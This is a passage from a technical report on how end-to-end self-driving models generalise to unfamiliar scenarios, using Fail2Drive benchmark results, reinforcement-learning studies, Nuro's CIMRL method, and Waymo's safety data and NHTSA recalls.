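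The 17 new scenario classes fall into four groups:

| Group | New scenario classes | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant things | Construction beside the road or in the opposite lane, objects the car can pass without steering, crowds on the pavement, pictures of a child or a red light | 4% |
| Slowing for unfamiliar causes | Animals, partly covered stop signs, a braking car without brake lights, an ordinary car that takes the right of way, pedestrians stepping out from behind unfamiliar objects | 7% |
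| Steering around unfamiliar obstacles | Parked cars at odd angles, altered construction sites, new objects in the lane | 34% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | A fully blocked road, a wall across the road, pedestrians walking in the lane, a pedestrian crossing at a construction site | 54% |

The last column gives the four strongest learned models' relative drop in the harmonic mean of driving score $D$ and success rate $S$. This mean, $2DS/(D+S)$, is low if either $D$ or $S$ is low.

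The 54% drop partly reflects how Gerstenecker and colleagues formed the pairs. For the blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane, the familiar route has no obstacle, and most models complete it easily. The drop therefore includes the ordinary difficulty of having to stop as well as the effect of unfamiliarity. Pairs in which one object replaces another, such as the zebra and the pedestrian, isolate unfamiliarity better.

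### Success on familiar and unfamiliar routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models and a rule-based expert three times each.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| ORION | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
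| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The success rate of the learned models fell by an average of 15 percentage points, or 22.8% in relative terms. SimLingo's fell by 24 points, a relative drop of 31%.

The expert's small loss shows that a car can complete nearly all the unfamiliar routes. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert, a version of PDM-Lite, to handle the new scenarios, so its result is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better.

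The driving score makes the problem look milder. SimLingo's fell by only 13%, from 82.6 to 71.7, because a car that hits something but still finishes the route keeps part of its score. A more serious consequence is that, within one kind of scenario, a car that never stops can get a higher driving score than cars that stop when they should, as *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes in tests of seven driving agents.

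### The blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians

On the fully blocked road, trucks, vans or hay bales cover every lane. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. CARLA's standard scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past, so the demonstrations never include this kind of wait. TransFuser++ handled this best of the four strongest models, but its combined score still fell by 27%. In one drive it correctly detected a vehicle across the road, but planned to continue at full speed and hit it.

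The wall also covers the whole road, and on four of the five wall routes it carries a full-size picture of a road. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to 0. In one drive, SimLingo reacted to the wall by trying to change lanes, although no lane was free. In another, it planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. The picture explains only some of these failures, because TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 uses no images.

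In the third scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks ahead of the car in its lane. The car should follow at a safe distance or overtake when there is room. The models often came too close to the pedestrians and hit them when they paused. SimLingo collided in 87% of these drives, and its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It slowed down, but its written explanation often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. Following a slow vehicle is common in its training data, but the skill evidently did not carry over to pedestrians.

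In all three scenarios, a competent driver on the same route would have met the same obstacle, so by the test from the start of the report, these are novel conditions rather than policy-induced shift. The paired routes also roughly show how much each cause matters. SimLingo failed on 21% of the familiar routes, where policy-induced shift may be the main problem, and on a further 24% when the scene changed.

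### Why exact positions were not enough

PlanT 2.0 is the clearest evidence that perception is not the only cause. It is a learned planner whose privileged input lists the objects around the car, so it does not have to find them in an image. It was the best learned model on the familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the unfamiliar ones. On the blocked road, its combined score dropped by 70%, the largest drop among the four strongest models.

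In tests on altered construction sites, PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes for cones in certain places rather than to avoid occupied space. With the usual cones, it had a combined score of 100. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large warning sign in the lane, the score fell to 0. Conversely, a single mailbox on the centre line, placed much like a cone, made the car swerve widely although its lane was free.

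Other models relied on different cues. Removing the warning sign lowered TransFuser++'s score from 33 to 0 but SimLingo's only from 76 to 56. When the obstacle was an unfamiliar object, all four models scored between 11 and 23, even when it was large and clearly visible. Many of these objects came from the same collection as CARLA's standard ones, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

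Perception failed in some cases. TransFuser++ sometimes failed to detect an object that was clearly present in its lidar data. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded better to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. Both models also tended to perceive parked cars at the angle usual in CARLA, even when the cars were parked at a different angle, though they sometimes got past them anyway.

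An explicit check for collisions can make up for much of this. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds one that examines each planned path before the car follows it, without changing the driving model. A separate detection system locates nearby objects, and fixed rules reject paths that look unsafe. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as braking, going around the obstacle or reversing, and the same rules check the result.

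With this system, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 52.5% to 85.0% on 80 unfamiliar routes and from 75.0% to 82.5% on their familiar counterparts. These figures exclude the routes used for calibration. The system does require extra training, because it includes additional detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles. It also takes seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre, which is too slow for many emergencies.

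Rejecting unsafe paths alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route over all the routes, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often stopped without finding another way forward. Better detection and the recovery manoeuvres together raised the success rate to 83.4%. Replacing the detections with exact simulator data raised it to 90.3%. Exact positions therefore help a planner that checks whether its path is free, although they did not prevent PlanT 2.0 from failing.

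*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also adds hand-designed skills to unchanged driving models. It raised SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive from 67.3% to 89.1%. However, coding agents revised the skills using records of runs on Bench2Drive and later on Fail2Drive, so neither benchmark is an unseen test of the final system. On Longest6 v2, which the team did not use for revisions, the system raised SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 47.

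### The role of reinforcement learning in these results

All seven learned models in the original comparison were trained to drive by imitation, but some of them imitated an expert that had learned from rewards. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list the expert behind six of them. TCP, UniAD, ORION and HiP-AD learned from Think2Drive, which was itself trained by reinforcement learning with privileged input. SimLingo and TransFuser++ learned from the rule-based PDM-Lite. (One table by Shi and colleagues labels ORION as a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, but their text describes it as driven by imitation.)

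The students of Think2Drive lost between 6 and 14 percentage points, and those of PDM-Lite lost 17 and 24. The smaller drops do not show that a reward-trained expert helps with novel conditions, because the models also differ in cameras, size and design. Three of the four Think2Drive students also had much less room to fall, since they already failed on about half or more of the familiar routes.

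Ling and colleagues also list later results. BridgeDrive, which uses cameras and lidar, has the highest success rates among the learned models, at 95.0% on familiar routes and 75.0% on unfamiliar ones. BevAD, the best camera-only model, has 83.3% and 68.7%. Driving on unfamiliar routes has clearly improved, but BridgeDrive's 20-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar routes is larger than TransFuser++'s. Ling and colleagues do not say that any model in this comparison was refined with rewards, so the results mainly measure imitation and give little evidence about combining it with reinforcement learning.

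Ling and colleagues' own method, BLUE, comes closest to learning from rewards, because it uses the outcomes of closed-loop drives. SimLingo can write text before planning or plan directly, and writing text helped on 14.5% of Bench2Drive routes and hurt on 23.6%. BLUE adds a small network that decides at each moment whether to write. To train this network, Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo both ways on about 400 training routes, five times each, and compared the success rates. They kept the rest of the model fixed.

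BLUE raised SimLingo's success rate by 8.9 points on Bench2Drive. On Fail2Drive, it raised the rate by 4.7 points on familiar routes and 4.0 on unfamiliar ones, leaving the gap between them at about 25 points. Learning from outcomes improved the model overall but did not make it less sensitive to unfamiliar elements. However, BLUE can only choose between two existing ways of driving, while reinforcement learning can change the driving itself. A direct test would measure the same policy's gap on all the route pairs before and after reinforcement learning.

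### What a reward can teach about an absent obstacle

There is a basic reason to expect the gap to survive reinforcement learning. Let $p(e)$ be the share of training drives that take place in environment $e$, meaning a particular road with its objects, weather and traffic. If $J_e(\pi_\theta)$ is the expected reward of the policy there, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\sum_e p(e)\,J_e(\pi_\theta),\qquad\text{using}\qquad \nabla J(\theta)=\sum_e p(e)\,\nabla J_e(\pi_\theta).$$

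The gradient $\nabla J$ gives the direction to change the weights. Within each environment, the policy's own actions determine which positions the car reaches. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the policy receives penalties there and learns to steer back, which is how closed-loop rewards reduce policy-induced shift.

But developers decide which environments exist, and the policy cannot change $p(e)$. If no training road has a wall across it, $p(e)$ is zero for every environment with such a wall, and no update depends on how the car would behave in front of one. A penalty for hitting any object makes no difference for objects that never appear. More exploration does not help either, because it takes the car to new positions among the same objects.

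Rewards also cannot distinguish a general rule from a shortcut when both lead to the same outcomes. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 training drives contain a construction site, always with cones. A policy that avoids occupied space and one that reacts only to cones then earn the same reward. If 100 of the sites instead have no cones, the second policy crashes there. At 100 points per crash, it loses 10,000 points, or 0.1 per drive on average, so the general rule now earns a higher reward. The difference is small, which is an argument for making such cases more common in training than on the road.

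Once a condition is in the simulator, rewards have an advantage over demonstrations. Imitation needs an expert that can already handle the condition, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had to extend PDM-Lite before it could demonstrate the new scenarios. With rewards, a policy could learn without a demonstration that stopping in front of a wall is better than hitting it. Researchers can use Fail2Drive's software to build more scenarios for this training, so they don't have to train on the benchmark's own.

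Practice with familiar hazards can also help a policy handle unfamiliar ones. Zhong and colleagues found that RoG-DAgger raised SimLingo's success rate by eight points on the unfamiliar routes but by only one on the familiar ones. A policy that has learned to brake when a collision is close may also brake for an object it has never encountered, provided it recognizes it as an obstacle. Reinforcement learning could plausibly have the same effect, but RoG-DAgger uses no rewards, so this result does not test that.

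### Reward-trained policies in new towns, weather and traffic

The evidence for reward-trained policies is most encouraging on new streets. CIRL's largest leads over imitation were in a new town with new weather, and GIGAFLOW's self-play policy drove well on real street layouts without further training. A new town consists largely of familiar parts, such as lanes, bends and junctions, so a skill like returning to the lane centre remains useful. GIGAFLOW's policy also received exact positions, so changes in the appearance of the streets did not affect it.

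Weather is harder for a camera-based policy, especially on unfamiliar roads. In hard rain, CIRL completed more than half of its routes in the training town but almost none in the new one. So its ability to recover from errors could not make up for the combined change of weather and town.

Results in unfamiliar traffic depend on how closely the test resembles the training. RTR did well in held-out highway emergencies, but it had been trained on other artificial ones. CRAFT improved SparseDriveV2 much less on Bench2Drive when the training scenarios came from a different collection.

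MindDrive, whose training includes reinforcement learning in CARLA, did much worse on Longest6 v2 than on Bench2Drive. Zhong and colleagues list a driving score of 78 for it on Bench2Drive, which has short routes. When they ran the released model on the longer routes of Longest6 v2, it scored 6 and completed 21% of the average route. ORION, which learned by imitation, also scored 78 on Bench2Drive, and on Longest6 v2 it scored 7 and completed 29%. The longer routes have more hazards and give errors more time to compound, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of novelty. It does show that training with rewards does not by itself make a policy robust outside the benchmark it was developed for.

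CLEAR showed the opposite pattern, improving a lot on Longest6 v2 and hardly at all on Bench2Drive. Route length may be one reason, and the training routes may be another. CLEAR's reinforcement learning used automatically generated routes from the same earlier project as Longest6 v2. Longest6 v2 has seven types of dangerous situation and Bench2Drive has 44, so if the training routes contained mainly those seven, the policy had little chance to practise the others.

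Shi and colleagues also tested CLEAR on nuScenes, a dataset of real camera recordings, although it had learned to drive only from simulated images. Its average displacement error was 0.49 m, the lowest in their comparison, which included models trained on nuScenes itself. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears, because the test is open loop and, as Gao and colleagues note in *LaWanle*, a model can achieve a low displacement error on nuScenes by simply extrapolating the car's current motion. The comparison also omits CLEAR's result before reinforcement learning, so the low error could come entirely from imitation.

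## Evidence from public roads (CIMRL, Waymo)

Almost all the results so far come from simulation. Simulated cameras don't have dirty lenses or face a low sun unless someone modelled those conditions. Real people, unlike replayed or rule-following traffic, may respond to the car by hesitating, waving it through or pushing in ahead of it. Simulated tests are also a poor guide to how often each situation occurs, because researchers often choose scenes for their difficulty. If a policy fails half the time in a situation that arises once in 100,000 miles, it fails there once in 200,000 miles on the road, but a test of 300 scenes could contain that situation thirty times or not at all.

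Driving on public roads is a good test of a policy only if there is enough of it and the developer publishes the results. RAD-2 and Alpamayo were both tested on roads, but over unreported distances. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, describes its method as the first scalable safe reinforcement-learning method to transfer from simulation to a real fleet.

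### Choosing among imitated motions

BC-SAC combines imitation and reward in one objective, whereas CIMRL separates them. In CIMRL, a motion generator, usually a model trained by imitation, proposes several paths, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses one. Choosing a path is much easier to learn than producing one from scratch, and it keeps the car's driving close to how people drive.

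CIMRL also separates reward from risk. One critic, $Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)$, estimates the future reward of path $a$ in situation $s$, such as progress along the route. Another, $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, estimates the future cost of safety violations such as collisions. In simplified form, the car follows the path

$$a^*=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\arg\max_{a:\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\epsilon}\ \frac{Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)}{f(Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a))} & \text{if any path has } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\[8pt] \displaystyle\arg\min_{a}\ Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

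where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk. The second line is a recovery policy, which ignores progress until a path with acceptable risk is available again. The function $f$ makes risky paths less attractive even below the limit, so that the car does not change its behaviour abruptly when it crosses it. One version is $f=\exp(\tau\lfloor Q_{\text{risk}}/\rho\rfloor)$, which rises in steps so that small errors in the risk estimate have no effect.

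For example, let $\epsilon=0.1$, $\tau=1$ and $\rho=0.04$, and suppose the car is behind a slow van. Overtaking has a task value of 10, but its risk of 0.3 is over the limit. Following closely has a task value of 6 and a risk of 0.09, which is within the limit, but $f$ reduces its value to $6/e^2\approx 0.8$. Following at a distance has a risk of 0.02 and keeps its full task value of 5, so the car drops back.

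Because collisions are rare, the critics would learn about risk very slowly from one-step updates. CIMRL therefore starts at the end of each recorded drive and works backwards, so a collision affects the estimates for many earlier decisions at once. An untrained critic can also do damage, so Booher and colleagues start its estimates within a plausible range. For instance, if the reward for progress is at most $\delta^*$ per step, no task value can exceed $\delta^*/(1-\gamma)$.

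Booher and colleagues write that this framework establishes safety guarantees, but the limit applies to a learned estimate of risk. A critic that has never been trained on examples of fallen trees may assign a low risk to a path that leads into one.

### Two simulated tests and an unreported road test

Booher and colleagues tested CIMRL in the Waymax simulator, with proposals from MTR, a model that predicts how road users will move. They compared CIMRL with MTR alone and with SAC using continuous controls.

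| Method | Distance from recorded path | Collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | 29.93 m | 41.29% | 14.22% |
| MTR, random choice by probability | 30.78 m | 43.28% | 15.39% |
| SAC | 0.58 m | 18.03% | 24.73% |
| CIMRL | 1.62 m | 16.76% | 21.65% |

CIMRL collided less than half as often as MTR but left the road more often. MTR was a weak baseline, since it ended up about 30 m from the recorded path on average. Its heading errors build up during a drive, and its goals turn with the car until they lie off the road. The cloned policy in GIGAFLOW's comparison collided about a ninth as often as MTR on Waymax, though the settings may have differed. SAC did nearly as well as CIMRL on collisions, so this test is little evidence that the imitated proposals were necessary.

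The second test simulated 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own data, with other road users who did not react, although Booher and colleagues present it under the heading "Real World". They list the cloned policy at 100% for both collisions and getting stuck, apparently as a reference level rather than an actual rate. On that scale, CIMRL scored 82.22% for collisions and 54.54% for getting stuck. Adding rule-based plans to the proposals lowered the figure for getting stuck to 16.98% but raised the one for collisions to 87.64%. The rules supplied manoeuvres that the imitation model had not proposed, but they also made it harder to choose among the proposals, and a car that gets stuck less often has more opportunities to hit something.

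Booher and colleagues write that after these simulations they could confidently run CIMRL policies on public roads. They don't report mileage, crash rate or number of interventions for that driving, and they don't compare CIMRL with the cloned policy on the road. CIMRL is therefore evidence that a company trusted such a policy enough to try it, but its measured gains all come from simulation.

### Waymo's description of its system

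Waymo has far more driverless experience. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, described the company's approach in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Thirumalai argues that log replay is insufficient, and credits simulation with reacting traffic with making techniques such as reinforcement learning possible. A separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving in the millions of miles that the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. (It reviews finished drives, unlike the critic networks that guide training.)

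The cars also carry an independent validation layer, which checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in this layer too. Thirumalai presents the layer as protection against the failures of pure end-to-end models, whose decisions are hard to explain, and repeats the warning about these models in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because some of its competitors rely on such models.

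A checker adds less safety when it makes the same mistakes as the planner. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 1% of those, one plan in a million is both dangerous and accepted. But if both systems misjudge the same unfamiliar object, the checker may miss nearly every dangerous plan that involves it. The car also needs another plan whenever the checker rejects one, as the tests of AutoAgent0 showed.

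Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps made in advance, so their safety record is not evidence for a camera-only end-to-end policy like those in most of the experiments above. The record also does not isolate the value of combining imitation with reinforcement learning, because it reflects the whole service, including the validation layer and restrictions on where and when the cars drive. Thirumalai's remarks on reinforcement learning do not connect BC-SAC, Waymo's earlier research, to the present fleet.

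### The safety record and its comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The human benchmark is based on the average crash rate in the areas where Waymo operates. The analysis counts every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

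The 82% reduction corresponds to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. Serious crashes are much rarer. In the data to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer of them, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three instead of 50 in 220 million miles. For a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the reduction could be between 82% and 99%. This range doesn't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

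The human rate of fifty serious crashes in 220 million miles is one per 4.4 million miles. A car using a new policy would have to drive about 13 million miles without a serious crash before its developer could be 95% confident that its rate was below the human one. A road test of a few thousand miles can reveal frequent faults, but it provides almost no evidence about serious crashes.

According to Quartz (2026), the research behind Waymo's comparison was peer-reviewed, but analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. About 90% of the miles up to March 2026 were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow is rare. An earlier version of Waymo's safety data used human benchmarks for surface streets, so that version would be a poor guide to safety on freeways.

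### Recalls after failures in unusual conditions

A driving system can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in particular situations. US companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. For a company that owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on driving. The manufacturer supplies the account in each recall report.

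Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had programmed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, after which the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025, it had updated every car so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

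In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that most incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. Either the update did not fully correct the behaviour or other causes led the cars to pass buses.

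NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, but wrongly decided to continue at reduced speed. While it developed a final remedy, Waymo stopped driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on such roads.

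Freeway construction zones led to two recalls. The first, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. By 29 June, it had installed software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it detects a possible one. It also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available.

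Similar incidents occurred about three months later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight cases of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

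Waymo announced another recall at the same time, for intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one car followed a police officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November. In August, Thirumalai had given an officer's hand signals as an example of what vision-language models help Waymo's cars interpret.

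### What would settle the cause

None of the official reports mentions imitation, reinforcement learning or covariate shift, and the field for describing the cause is blank in all three. A human driver would have met the same buses, water and cones, but this does not show that the conditions were novel, because Waymo's training may have contained many examples. It also does not rule out that the car's own earlier driving contributed, for example through its speed or where it stopped.

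Outside investigators would need the sensor recording, the objects the car detected, the paths it considered and the validation layer's result for the path it followed to find out which part of the system failed. If the car detected the cones and the layer approved a path between them, the failure was in planning and validation. If the car never detected the cones, better planning would not have been enough.

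A further experiment would be needed to distinguish policy-induced shift from a novel condition. Waymo could run the same software in simulation from the positions and speeds of human drivers approaching the same scene. If the software failed only from the position it had reached itself, policy-induced shift would be the better explanation. To show that the condition was novel, Waymo would also have to search its recordings and simulated scenes for similar cases and publish how many it found.

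Attributing a driving system's failures to imitation or its successes to reinforcement learning requires knowing which components learned from demonstrations and which from rewards. The most direct evidence would come from comparing versions trained with and without rewards on the same scenes, with several training runs of each.

Incident counts also have to be compared with the number of encounters. Twelve citations would be a high failure rate for 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, and a much lower one for 100,000. NHTSA issued *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to determine the scope of the school-bus problem and find similar incidents. Its 2026 inquiry is also meant to determine causes, so it may reveal more of this information.
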